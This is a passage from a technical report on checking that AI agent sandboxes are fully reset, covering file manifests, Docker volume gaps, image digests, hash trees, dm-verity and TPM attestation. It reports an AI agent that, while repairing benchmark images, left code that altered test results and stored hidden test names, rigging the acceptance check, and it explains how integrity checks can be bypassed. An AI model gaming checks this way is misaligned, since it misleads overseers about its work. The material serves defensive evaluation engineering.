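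The rules need the same protection as the manifest, since anyone who can edit them can switch off the check for any folder. Tripwire therefore applies the masks saved with the baseline rather than those in the current configuration file. For several months, Kim and Spafford resisted adding an easy way to update the baseline because they feared administrators would become careless with it. Users later said the update feature was among the program's most important.

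### Removing volatile fields before comparing

When the state is a database or a service's records, an operator can often remove the noisy fields and compare everything else exactly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, do this while building training data for agents that use tools. An agent first explores an environment from a starting state and changes something, which leaves a final state *s*. Their system writes a task that asks for this outcome, restores the starting state and has an agent carry out the task, which leaves a second final state *s′*. The system accepts the second run only if

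φ(*s′*) = φ(*s*),

where φ removes timestamps, temporary identifiers and records about the run itself. Each kind of environment needs its own φ, because a field that is noise in one may be essential in another.

An operator could compare the state after a reset with the baseline in the same way. But φ maps many different states to the same result, so a match doesn't show whether the fields φ removed were reset. Yuan and colleagues remove a field only if it doesn't affect the meaning of the task. That rule suits their purpose, but it removes too much for an operator who wants to rule out all carry-over. If a shop's next order number is 1,001 in the baseline and 1,043 after the reset, the task may be unaffected, but the later agent can tell that somebody placed 42 orders.

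The comparison is much simpler if the designers plan for it from the start. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, stores its apps' data and system settings as structured text (JSON) and divides them into layers. Public content, such as posts and products, is read-only. An agent's changes go into a separate layer with the current user's data, and the screen shows the two layers combined. The simulator resets and compares only the layer that agents can change.

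The simulated phone is designed so that the reset and the check both cover exactly the state the agent can change. An operator doesn't have to guess which of thousands of files an app might have written to. The simulator can also restore a saved state in milliseconds, so comparing after every reset takes little time.

Wu and colleagues use the comparison to find side effects, meaning changes that the task did not call for. Across nine agents, between 4.7% and 14.5% of episodes had at least one, and more capable agents did not consistently cause fewer. Open-source models specialised for operating screens had similar success rates, from 12.9% to 15.4%, but their share of episodes with side effects ranged from 7.6% to 14.1%. These figures cover changes made during a session, not changes that survived a reset. Still, because agents can make changes the task did not call for, an operator shouldn't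 check only what the task was supposed to change.

This convenience depends on the apps being simulations, which imitate the screens of everyday apps without reproducing the companies' servers. Most operators can't replace their real software with simulations. The JSON state also excludes the browser and the host computer, although an agent that can only tap and type on the simulated screen has little opportunity to change them.

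### Checking from inside and from outside

A program that runs inside the environment gets its information about files from the operating system, so its results are only as reliable as that system. An agent with administrator rights might have replaced a standard tool or installed software that filters file listings. Kim and Spafford made Tripwire self-contained so that it would not depend on other programs that someone might have altered, but it still depended on the operating system.

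The alternative is to shut the machine down and read its disk from another system. Microsoft's Strider GhostBuster, the subject of the 2005 paper by Wang and colleagues, first listed the files and auto-start registry entries from inside the running Windows. The computer then booted a clean copy of Windows from a CD, and the tool listed the same disk again. Software that had been hiding files or entries wasn't running during the second scan, so anything that appeared only in the second list had been hidden during the first.

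This method differs from Tripwire's, which compares the same view at two different times. Wang and colleagues call theirs a cross-view comparison and Tripwire's a cross-time comparison. A cross-time comparison can find any change to the files it covers, but it also reports all the legitimate ones. A cross-view comparison produces very little noise, since ordinary programs rarely hide, but it cannot find a leftover file that isn't hidden.

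GhostBuster also had a faster mode that stayed inside the running system and compared the normal listings with a direct reading of the disk's own index and the hive files. Wang and colleagues tested it on programs that hid files, registry entries or processes:

| Hidden items | Programs tested | Programs detected | Time for the inside scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines, 38 minutes on one with a much fuller disk |
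| Auto-start registry entries | 6 | 6 | 18 to 63 seconds |
| Processes and loaded modules | 5 | 5 | 1 to 5 seconds |

There were twelve programs in all, some of which appear in more than one row. The normal process scan missed one of them, and only an advanced mode that read a different list in the kernel found it. A program with enough privileges could also interfere with the direct readings, so the paper treats the scan from a clean system as more fundamental. Booting from the CD added one and a half to three minutes.

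The inside file scans produced no false alarms. The outside scans produced a few, because the system went on writing files between the first listing and the restart. All but one of the eight machines had two or fewer, mostly logs, temporary browser files and files that Windows prepares to speed up loading. The other had seven, which fell to two when the researchers turned off a management service. These counts are low partly because the tool looked only for files missing from one of the two lists. A manifest that also compares contents would flag every log that had grown in the meantime.

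The most relevant test for agent environments used a virtual machine. Wang and colleagues scanned an infected machine from inside, powered it down and read its virtual disk from the host. Comparing the two scans revealed all the hidden files with no false alarms, because both covered the same disk image. Operators of virtual machines can do this without using a CD or visiting the machine. They can also compare the outside listing with the baseline manifest, which finds both hidden and visible files.

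The programs in these tests are two decades old, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current malicious software, but the reasoning behind the outside scan still holds. An outside scan also has an advantage when nothing is hiding, because the host can open the disk read-only and leave it unchanged, whereas a check from inside writes logs and may update access times.

An outside scan requires a shutdown, needs the key if the disk is encrypted, and doesn't cover memory. It also covers only the disks that the operator chooses to open on the host, whereas every mounted volume appears as an ordinary folder to a program running inside the environment. The researchers excluded code in firmware and in the disk's boot sectors from their study.

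A check run from inside the environment can miss files on the system disk because a mounted volume can hide them. Docker's documentation page *Volumes* explains that mounting a volume over a folder that already contains files hides those files. They reappear if a later container starts without the mount. A thorough check therefore reads the system disk without its mounts, then reads each volume separately.

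### What Docker's diff command leaves out

Docker's built-in docker diff command could serve as a partial reset check. According to Docker's manual page, it lists the files and folders in a container that have changed since the container was created, marking each as added, deleted or changed. The code in Docker's *image_changes.go* produces this list by comparing the container's filesystem with the image from which the container started, but it does not open any volumes.

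A user on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had this problem with MongoDB, a database program. The user started a MongoDB container, stored one record and stopped the container. The diff command listed three changes: a change to the administrator's home folder, a new file there with the history of database commands, and a change to the temporary folder. It listed none of the database's own files, yet the record was still there when the user restarted the container. The MongoDB image keeps its data in a volume by default, so the record was never in the layer that the command examines.

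This output is close to the reverse of what someone checking a reset needs. It lists three changes in the container's writable layer, which Docker destroys when the operator deletes the container, but omits the record in the volume, which can survive. Running the command on the replacement container would not help either, because its writable layer is new and the output would be almost empty whatever the volume contained.

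Whether the record reaches the next session depends on how the operator starts the new container. If the volume has no name, Docker creates a new one for each new container and does not automatically reuse the old one. Docker Compose starts containers from a configuration file, and if that file names a volume, Docker attaches the same volume on every run. The next agent would then find the earlier session's records in the database, but docker diff would show nothing.

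The operator can close this gap with a second command, docker inspect, which lists every volume and host folder attached to a container. Each one needs its own manifest or reset. When Docker creates a new volume over a folder that has files in the image, it normally copies those files into the volume, so the operator can use the image's copy of the folder as the baseline for the volume's first manifest.

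## Hashing the golden image

A manifest has a line for every file, and a desktop system can hold hundreds of thousands of files. If every fresh environment starts from the same stored image, the operator can check that image with a single hash instead. The check needs no ignore list, because a stored image, unlike a running machine, should never change. But a mismatch doesn't show which file is different.

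For a virtual disk stored as one file, the operator only needs to hash that file. Container images need an extra step because they come in several pieces.

### One digest for a container image

A digest is a hash prefixed with the name of the function that produced it, such as "sha256:" followed by 64 hexadecimal digits. In the Open Container Initiative (OCI) image standard, each layer of an image is an archive, usually compressed, with its own digest. The image's settings, such as environment variables, are stored in another small file, which also has a digest. A short text file called the image manifest lists all these digests, and the manifest's own digest is the digest of the whole image.

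Changing one character in a file changes the digest of its layer's archive, which changes that layer's line in the image manifest and therefore the image digest. Anyone who knows the correct image digest can therefore download the pieces from an untrusted server, check the manifest's hash against that digest, and then check each piece against its line in the manifest. A different digest doesn't prove that the files differ, because compressing identical files with different settings also changes it.

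Docker makes this check when it downloads an image. It then unpacks the layers into ordinary folders on the host and doesn't hash them again when it starts a container. Someone with administrator rights on the host could edit an unpacked file, and Docker would still report the approved digest. To catch this, the host has to check the data when a program reads it, but hashing the whole disk on every read would be far too slow.

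### A hash tree with four blocks

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a program check one small part of a disk without reading the rest. A program builds the tree by splitting the disk into blocks of equal size and hashing each block. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, repeating this until one hash is left, the root hash.

In an example small enough to work by hand, each block is a four-digit number, and its "hash" is the remainder after division by 97, written with two digits.

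| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the four blocks | 1204, 3380, 5127, 9046 | 40, 82, 83, 25 |
| Join and hash the first pair | 4082 | 08 |
| Join and hash the second pair | 8325 | 80 |
| Join and hash the two results | 0880 | 07 (the root) |

If the third block changes from 5127 to 5128, its hash becomes 84. The second pair becomes 8425, which hashes to 83, and the root changes from 07 to 10, the remainder of 0883.

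To check the third block alone, a program needs only the block, the trusted root and two stored hashes, 25 for the fourth block and 08 for the first pair. It hashes the block's contents, 5127, to get 83, joins 83 with 25 to get 80, and joins 08 with 80 to get 07, which it compares with the trusted root. With *N* blocks joined in pairs, a check takes about log₂ *N* such steps, or twenty for a million blocks. The stored hashes can sit on the same untrusted disk as the data, because changing one of them would change the computed root.

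Division by 97 is useless as protection, since the block 5224 also leaves a remainder of 83 and would pass unnoticed. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different block with the same hash.

### Checking each block on every read

The Linux feature dm-verity applies a hash tree to a whole disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 4,096-byte blocks. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into one block and the tree needs few levels. At that size, a 40 GB image has 9,765,625 data blocks, and the tree adds four levels of hash blocks, with 76,294, 597, 5 and 1 blocks. The tree takes up about 315 MB, or 0.8% of the image.

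When a program reads data from a disk protected by dm-verity, the kernel hashes the block and checks it against a hash tree, up to the root. If the hashes don't match, the read fails. Some settings weaken this protection. One logs the corruption but lets the read go ahead, which defeats the purpose of a reset check. Another checks each data block only the first time the kernel reads it, which saves work but misses later changes made while the machine is running. Even without these settings, dm-verity reports a disk as valid if every check so far has passed, so a changed block can go unnoticed until something reads it.

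A dm-verity disk is read-only, so the agent's changes have to go somewhere else, usually into an overlay that the operator discards to reset the environment. But the hash tree doesn't cover the overlay.

The root hash must also come from a trustworthy source, since an intruder who can replace both the disk and the root hash can make them match. The kernel can require the root hash to be signed by a key it already trusts. This still relies on the kernel being the right one, which has to be checked by measuring software as it boots. A related feature, fs-verity, builds the same kind of tree for a single file, according to kernel documentation hosted by AlmaLinux. It suits a few important programs on a disk that otherwise has to stay writable.

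### What a match proves

If the digests match, the stored image is the one somebody approved. A match doesn't prove that the running environment came from that image, that nothing writable was attached afterwards, or that the image was clean when it was approved.

When machines share a base image, a correct hash of that image doesn't show that the running environment was reset. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on macOS, each virtual machine reads from a shared 52 GB image and writes its changes to a separate layer of about 1 GB, so the agent never changes the base image. If a faulty script kept the old layer, the next agent would find the previous agent's files, but the base image would still have the right hash. Some systems reuse machines on purpose. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes software that can pass a finished agent's virtual machine, including its files and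 open windows, to the next agent when the second task depends on the first.

So the operator also needs a record, for each session, that the environment was new and which digest it started from. Several 2026 benchmarks create a new environment for every run:

- Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, began each of 9,600 runs in a fresh container made from a verified image.
- *LegacyWorld* (2026) starts a fresh Windows virtual machine from a fixed base image and discards the overlay after scoring.
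- *EvoRiskBench* (2026) saves time by preparing containers in advance, but never returns a used one to the pool.

After a reinstall, the operator can test the reset more directly by hashing the rewritten disk before its first boot, when it should still match the image block for block.

The image digest does not cover writable attachments because the operator adds them when starting the environment. *OptiMAS* (2026), a system for improving teams of agents, copies the working folder from the image to the host, then mounts the copy in the container. The digest covers the original folder but not the copy that the agent edits. A disk hash also leaves out saved memory. *OS-Wizard* keeps a machine's runtime state in its own file, which needs a separate hash.

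### Tags and digests

People usually refer to a container image by a tag, a readable name such as "python:3.13" or "latest". Whoever controls the image can move the tag to different contents. If an operator resets to "agent-base:latest" on Monday and again on Friday, the two sessions may start from different images even with the same command. Docker's *Image digests* page therefore recommends digests, which always refer to the same contents.

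One image tag can cover versions for several kinds of processor, and the list of these versions has its own digest. Two hosts with different processors can record the same list digest while running different software, so it is better to record the digest of the version for each host's processor.

The test system in *Relic* (2026) accepts an image reference only if it consists of "sha256:" followed by 64 hexadecimal digits, and otherwise records a failure. This catches a tag used in place of a digest, but not a well-formed digest of the wrong image. Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, records the digest of the base image but points out that the language model runs on an outside service, where the same model name may later refer to a different version.

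### Why a rebuild is not a copy

A build recipe can't replace a stored image, because rebuilding from it may fail or produce an image with a different digest. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 3,836, or 72%, succeeded again. The researchers could obtain the original image for 1,116 of these, and none of the rebuilt images had the original digest.

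Timestamps explain some of the differences, since none of the projects used Docker's option for keeping timestamps constant. But file contents also changed in all but four of the rebuilt images, and in half of the rebuilt images more than 34% of the files differed. The researchers could compare software packages in 1,096 pairs of images, and 70 of those pairs had the same version of every package.

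An operator who rebuilds the image for every reset therefore can't expect the digest to match, and may be giving later agents a different environment. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, instead stores finished images and refers to them by digest. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, likewise certify a particular digest, not the recipe used to build it. They still dropped four task sequences because the results varied between runs on the same digest.

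Reproducible builds are still worth the effort where they are feasible. If two people build the image independently and get the same digest, the image contains what the recipe produces and nothing added by one builder's machine, so others don't have to trust whoever built it.

### Who approved the image, and what they looked at

The operator should keep the list of approved digests where neither the agent nor its host machine can write to it. If the account that runs agents can also upload images and edit the list, one mistake or intrusion can change both the image and its approved digest, and the check will still pass.

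The person who approves an image can sign its digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, even if the image comes from an untrusted store. The private key must be protected. Old signatures also stay valid, so a check that accepts any signed image would accept last year's version. The operator should therefore require a specific digest as well as a signature.

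Neither measure helps if the image was already contaminated. Cuadron and Gupta had this problem with their benchmark, which gives coding agents sequences of 20 requests. They needed working images for 397 sequences, and 225 worked immediately. An AI agent repaired another 167 by editing their build recipes. The researchers tested each repaired image by replaying the human developers' changes in it and running the project's tests.

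An audit then found that some of the repaired images were rigged. Some contained code that changed passing test results to failures, because the rules required certain tests to fail before the developers' change. Others had the names of hidden tests stored in their layers. The acceptance test had run inside the images it was assessing, so the rigged code could alter its result. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 suspect images and moved the grading to a separate container. A digest check would not have caught these images, because nobody had altered them after approval.

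An inspection before approval can include the steps they used to clean the remaining images. They rebuilt each project's git store from scratch with only the permitted history, because deleted entries can remain after git's own clean-up. Rebuilding it would also remove the kind of leftover history that helped Claude in Anthropic's tests. Scripts and agents then checked for stray credentials, unreachable git entries and files in the temporary folder.

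### How a new snapshot can preserve old leftovers

Residual state can also enter the baseline through ordinary maintenance. Suppose an agent leaves a file of notes on a virtual machine. Before anyone resets the machine, an administrator installs a security update and saves a new snapshot as the golden image. Every later reset will restore the notes, and every hash check will pass, because the notes are now part of the approved image.

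*SWE-Residual* (2026) does something similar on purpose, to test how coding agents cope with another agent's unfinished work. For tasks that involve a whole machine, the experimenters replay the first agent's commands in a fresh environment and save a checkpoint of the files and running processes. Each later agent gets its own copy, including the first agent's command history. Every restore works correctly, but it brings back the residue of an earlier session.

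Used environments can also hide faults in the baseline. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had AI agents build 198 test cases for software tools and reran each stage of the work in a fresh container. An agent may rely on software already installed in its own environment, so its test case works there but fails on another machine. If the researchers had saved the agents' containers as images instead, such a case would have seemed to work despite its incomplete build scripts.

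The safer approach is to change the recipe and build again from a clean base. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces programming tasks, runs an installation script on a clean image, saves the result and tests it in a new container before accepting it. *FACET* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that work in a terminal, repeats the full build after every fix and never accepts a task from a container that someone has been repairing.

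As the rebuilding experiment showed, a fresh build may also bring in new package versions, so it needs its own approval and digest. Before approving it, the operator can compare its file manifest with the previous image's. In the example above, the update would explain the changed system files but not the notes.

### How long hashing takes, and what sampling misses

Hashing takes at least as long as reading the data. At 500 MB per second, a 40 GB image takes 40,000 / 500 = 80 seconds. A drive that reads 2 GB per second brings this down to 20 seconds, provided the processor can hash that fast.

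Hashing a golden image can take much longer than a quick reset. MacAgentBench starts a virtual machine in under 30 seconds by sharing its base image, whereas copying the full 52 GB took about five minutes. Hashing that image at 500 MB per second would take 104 seconds, more than three times as long as the start. But up to seven machines on a host can share the base image, so the operator can hash it once before a batch of sessions and keep it read-only until the batch ends. Alternatively, dm-verity checks each block as it is read, which spreads the hashing time over the session.

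Another way to save time is to check a random sample of blocks against the hash tree. Suppose *k* of the *N* blocks have changed. One randomly chosen block is unchanged with probability 1 − *k*/*N*. If the program makes *n* independent choices, all of them miss the changed blocks with probability (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ, so the chance of detecting the change is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

For the 40 GB image, a 1% sample is about 97,656 blocks.

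| Changed blocks | Amount of data | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 KB | 1% |
| 10 | 41 KB | 9.5% |
| 100 | 410 KB | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4.1 MB | Over 99.99% |

Checking a sample of blocks will probably reveal a copy that stopped halfway, since that leaves millions of blocks wrong. It is a poor way to find an earlier agent's notes, because a short text file fits into one block and saving it changes only a few others, such as those that hold the folder listing.

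The formula allows the program to pick the same block twice. If it never repeats a block, the chance of finding a single changed block is exactly *n*/*N*. A 95% chance then requires reading 95% of the image. This takes 76 seconds, compared with 80 for the whole image, and longer if reading blocks in random order is slower than reading them in sequence.

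## Attesting what booted

A matching digest shows that the stored image is the approved one, but the machine may have started from something else. Attestation reduces this uncertainty by providing a signed statement, from trusted hardware or its virtual equivalent, about which software the machine loaded. On most PCs and servers, the statement comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that keeps its keys and records separate from the rest of the computer.

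### How a machine records its own start

A computer starts in stages. The firmware runs first and loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the first ordinary program. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash, known as a measurement, to the TPM.

The TPM has 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) for these measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which makes the TPM compute

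PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining the two values. Restarting the computer sets the boot registers back to a known value, normally zero. Apart from a restart, extending is the only way to change them.

The first piece of firmware to run, called the root of trust, can't be measured independently because nothing runs before it. The operator has to trust the manufacturer for this piece, which usually sits in memory that software can't easily change.

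Measured boot alone doesn't stop a machine from starting an altered kernel, so somebody has to examine the record afterwards to detect the change. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) contrasts it with verified boot (or secure boot), in which each stage checks the next one's signature and normally halts if the check fails.

### A changed kernel, worked by hand

The toy hash from the hash-tree example, the remainder after division by 97, also works here. Suppose all the stages use one register, which starts at 00. The bootloader's measurement is 31, the first program's is 12, and the kernel's is 58 if it is the approved version and 59 if someone has altered it.

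| Step | With the approved kernel | With the altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware measures the bootloader | 0031 gives 31 | 0031 gives 31 |
| The bootloader measures the kernel | 3158 gives 54 | 3159 gives 55 |
| The kernel measures the first program | 5412 gives 77 | 5512 gives 80 |

The register ends at 80 instead of 77, even though only one of the three components is different.

The order of the measurements matters too, because each result feeds into the next. If the same three measurements arrived with the kernel before the bootloader, the register would go from 58 to 11 and end at 45. (Real machines spread the measurements over several registers. Swapping two that go to different registers leaves both final values unchanged.)

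By the time the altered kernel gains control, the register already holds 55. The kernel can report a false measurement of the first program, but it can't undo the measurement already taken of itself. To hide the alteration, it would have to find a false measurement *x* for which H(55 ‖ *x*) = 77. This is easy with the toy hash, where *x* = 09 works because 5509 leaves a remainder of 77. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

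### From the register to a decision

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties involved. The attester is the machine under examination, here the one the operator has just reset. The verifier evaluates the attester's evidence. The relying party acts on the result, and in an agent system this would be the scheduler that decides whether to send the next task. One program can be both verifier and relying party, but it should run somewhere the agent can't reach.

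The exchange between them has changed little since Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, described it:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. The result is a quote.
3. The machine returns the quote with its event log, which lists every measurement in order.
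4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. An old quote fails here because it contains a different nonce.
5. The verifier replays the log by starting from zero and applying the extend formula to each entry. The results must equal the signed register values.
6. The verifier compares the entries with reference values, which usually come from whoever built the software.

The TPM has little storage, so the log is kept in the machine's ordinary memory. Other software could edit it there, but that wouldn't help an intruder much. In the example, a log that listed the approved kernel's 58 would replay to 77, while the quote would still contain 80. An accurate log is useful because the number 80 alone doesn't identify the component that changed.

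The verifier also has to know which machine produced the quote. *Peacock* (2026), a paper about monitoring firmware, has the verifier confirm that the signing key belongs to that machine's TPM. Without this check, an address mix-up in a large fleet could lead the operator to accept a clean machine's quote as if it came from a machine that nobody had reset.

### What the event log can leave out

Replaying the log shows that it matches the registers, but not that the machine measured everything it should have. Lacko and Švenda studied this by placing a relay between a virtual machine and its software TPM and recording every command from outside. They mainly studied systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems. They tested versions from 2020 to 2025, booting each 1,000 times.

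The basic boot measurements agreed with the log. But some optional tools that run later in start-up extend registers and record this in separate files instead of the standard event log. A verifier that requests only the standard log can't reproduce the signed values of those registers, so a healthy machine would seem to fail.

Updates can also move a measurement to another register. The systemd bootloader used to record the kernel's command line, the options passed to the kernel at start-up, in register 8, but from version 251 it used register 12. An operator who checks only register 8 would see one unexplained mismatch after the upgrade. If the operator then accepted the new value, they would no longer be checking the command line.

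AWS made a similar omission in a tool that computes reference values for its customers. According to a security advisory reposted by Miggo, the tool's output did not include register 12 until version 1.1.0. A policy copied from the earlier output would accept any value in that register.

If no stage measures a component, the log and the quote will still agree without it. Lacko and Švenda acknowledge that their tool can't detect this omission either, because there is no command to intercept.

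### Files loaded after the boot

Measured boot usually ends soon after the kernel starts, but almost all of an agent's session happens after that. Sailer and colleagues at IBM broadened the method to cover programs that start after boot. Their modified Linux kernel hashed each program, library and kernel module when it was loaded, before it could run. The kernel added each hash to a list in memory and extended a TPM register with it. To save time, it did not rehash unchanged files.

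The lists were short. A workstation used for writing, programming and browsing had no more than 500 entries, and a typical web server had about 250. The final register value is still hard to predict because programs load in a different order each time, so the verifier has to replay the list and look up each entry separately.

This approach can find things that a manifest misses. Hashing a web server's usual configuration file doesn't show that the server used it, because someone may have started the server with an option that points to a different file. Sailer and colleagues wanted to measure the file the program actually loaded.

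The method is now part of Linux as the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to the documentation page *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA typically uses register 10, and the first entry in its list of measurements is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties the list to the boot that came before it. A set of rules determines which files IMA measures. It measures each file on first access, so it won't detect a later change to the copy in memory.

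The timing is a serious weakness for a reset check. A script left by an earlier agent can stay on the disk unlisted until the next agent runs it, and by then the session is already contaminated. If the next agent only reads a leftover file of notes, the file may never be listed, because the rules usually cover mainly programs and sensitive system files.

Extending the rules to all data would not help much on an ordinary server. Sailer and colleagues give the example of a bookshop's order database, whose correct hash a verifier cannot predict. An operator who resets environments does know what the database should contain, but comparing it directly with the baseline is simpler than waiting for a program to open it.

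### Virtual TPMs and cloud baselines

A virtual machine can have a virtual TPM, which is a program on the host that behaves like the chip. The agent can reach it from inside the machine only through the normal TPM commands. The virtual TPM's attestations are only as trustworthy as the host, so an operator who rents machines is relying on the cloud provider.

AWS (2025) introduced a service of this kind for its cloud machines, including those with GPUs and other AI chips. The customer builds a machine image, and a tool computes reference measurements of its contents during the build (AWS, *Attestable AMIs*). The customer then checks whether a running machine has the same measurements. The images also use dm-verity, which uses a hash tree to check disk blocks as the kernel reads them. If the measured start-up files include the tree's root hash, the customer can verify the whole read-only disk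 from a few register values.

Sailer and colleagues saw two problems with an earlier system called Terra, which hashed a virtual disk block by block. A 4 GB disk produced about 20 MB of hashes, and a changed block hash was hard to interpret. A root hash reduces the 20 MB to a few dozen bytes, but it doesn't make it any easier to identify which file changed.

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that registers 0 and 1 generally cover the earliest boot code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps both values constant so that it can update this code safely. The registers therefore match after every boot and can't show which version of the code ran.

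Google takes the baseline from a boot rather than the build. According to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*, a machine fails the integrity check if its measurements differ from its baseline. If the operator expected the difference, for instance because of a system update, they replace the baseline with the measurements from the most recent boot. Otherwise, they should stop the machine and investigate.

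If an agent altered the bootloader during the same session in which an update changed the kernel, the operator would attribute the failed check to the update and accept both changes. Administrators who made their first Tripwire manifest on a compromised machine had the same problem. Computing the reference values from the image at build time avoids this problem, because no agent has used the image yet.

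### Coping with updates

Keeping attestation reference values current is much less of a problem for agent sandboxes than for an office with hundreds of laptops that update themselves at different times. Every sandbox machine starts from one golden image. The operator already has to approve a new digest whenever that image changes, and can compute and approve the new reference values in the same step. The common objection that reference values change with every update applies more to the office, where people will soon start accepting new values without looking if each new kernel sets off an alarm.

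During a gradual rollout, two versions will be in use at once. Birkholz and colleagues allow the verifier to compare a measurement with a set of acceptable values, so the operator can add the new version to the set and remove the old one when the rollout ends. This is easier with log entries than with final register values. Three components with two acceptable versions each have six acceptable log entries, but they can produce 2³ = 8 final values in a shared register. With ten components, the figures are 20 and 1,024.

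Sailer and colleagues suggest that the verifier measure each software update itself and add the result to its database. The verifier can also reclassify an old version as untrusted once somebody finds a vulnerability in it. The IETF is working on a common format for outside suppliers to publish reference values for their software. The proposal had reached its tenth numbered revision by early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

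Firmware is harder to manage because the operator rarely builds it. Lacko and Švenda know of no precise documentation of what virtual firmware measures, even when it is open source, so they could only compare its measurements between runs and look for unexpected changes. An operator can do the same by booting a new image several times before approving it and checking whether any measurement varies.

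### Launch measurements in confidential virtual machines

An operator who uses a confidential virtual machine doesn't have to trust the host. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. The processor also measures the machine's initial contents and signs the result. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates, so the operator can verify what started without relying on the cloud provider.

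This launch measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines. Two machines with different operating systems and disks could therefore have the same measurement.

*SNPGuard* (2024) describes a way to extend it:

1. Before the launch, the host inserts the hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line into the firmware's memory.
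2. The processor measures the firmware with these hashes inside it, so they become part of the signed launch measurement.
3. When the firmware runs, it hashes the three items again and refuses to boot if any of them doesn't match.

A nonce from the owner goes into a 64-byte field of the report, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

The method doesn't require a trustworthy host, because a wrong hash would change the launch measurement and a wrong kernel would stop the boot. As with AWS's images, a root hash on the command line can extend the protection to a read-only disk. The processor doesn't update the launch measurement after launch, so it doesn't cover files an agent writes later.

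### GPUs and management controllers

A server contains other computers besides its main processor. A GPU runs its own firmware, and so does the management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely even when its operating system is off. The main TPM's registers may contain nothing about either device, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't change their firmware.

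Birkholz and colleagues treat such a machine as a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects it for the verifier. Their example is a large network router with several slots. Each slot measures its own boot, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. A GPU server would work the same way, with the main system passing on signed measurements from the GPU and the management controller. The operator needs reference values for each device's firmware and has to decide what to do with a device that can't produce evidence.

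AWS offers attestation for instances with GPUs, but the measurement it describes covers the machine image, not the GPU's firmware. Even a signed measurement of that firmware wouldn't show that the GPU's memory is empty.

### What a matching quote shows about a reset

In the earlier example, a coding agent has administrator rights in a Linux virtual machine, which the operator resets by discarding the disk overlay and booting from the golden image. Attestation can help with one of the four gaps that a disk comparison leaves. The agent could have changed the boot settings in the virtual firmware, which the operator may not have replaced. On a platform that follows the industry's recommendations, a changed firmware setting should alter register 0 or 1. It would not on AWS, where those registers are constant.

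The quote doesn't help with the records in the mounted volume, the packages in the shared cache or the contents of the GPU's memory, because it has no entry for them.

Like the hash of a shared base image, the quote can match even when a faulty script has kept the old overlay. The measurements of the firmware, bootloader and kernel will all be correct if the earlier agent never changed them.

A matching quote is good evidence that the machine booted the approved software, but weak evidence that what an agent usually leaves behind has been removed. It is most useful together with a file comparison, because a check that runs inside the machine is reliable only if the kernel hasn't been tampered with, and attestation can show that the approved kernel started.

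### Machines that resume instead of booting

All this assumes that the machine booted after the reset, but to save time, operators resume many agent sandboxes from a snapshot that includes memory instead of booting them. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) describes a TPM register as a record of everything extended into it since the most recent boot. A resumed machine hasn't rebooted, so its registers may describe a boot from weeks earlier.

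The documentation for QEMU, the hypervisor that OS-Wizard uses, supports this reading. QEMU's virtual TPM needs the machine's firmware to initialise it at start-up. When QEMU saves a machine or takes a snapshot, it also saves the TPM's state. Restoring the machine restores that state, so the registers contain the same values they had at the time of the save.

A fresh nonce doesn't solve the problem, because the TPM will sign it together with the old register values and the signature will be valid. Birkholz and colleagues warn more generally that a machine may have produced the signed values long before the signing, even when a nonce shows that the signing was recent.

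As a result, different histories can produce the same register values. The table assumes that the earlier agent did not change any component the boot process measures.

| What happened between two sessions | Boot registers | Are the earlier agent's files gone from the system disk? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine booted from the golden image with a new overlay | Match | Yes |
| The machine booted with the old overlay | Match | No |
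| The machine resumed from a snapshot made before any session | Match, from the boot before the snapshot | Yes |
| The machine resumed from a snapshot made after the earlier session | Match, from the boot before that session | No |
| The reset never ran, and the machine stayed on | Match, from the boot before the earlier session | No |

IMA can sometimes distinguish a machine that stayed on from one that was returned to a clean snapshot. If the machine stayed on, its measurement list may still include a program that only the earlier agent ran. Returning to the snapshot should remove that entry. But an agent that ran only programs already on the list would add nothing to it.

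A boot counter can show whether the machine restarted. Sailer and colleagues proposed including one in the measurements to catch a compromised machine that reboots between two checks to hide what it did. An operator who expects a reboot can instead require the counter to have gone up since the last session. If it hasn't, the machine either resumed from a snapshot or was never reset. The generation identifier can help tell these apart, since it should change when the hypervisor restores a snapshot.

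Other platforms differ from QEMU in ways that matter:

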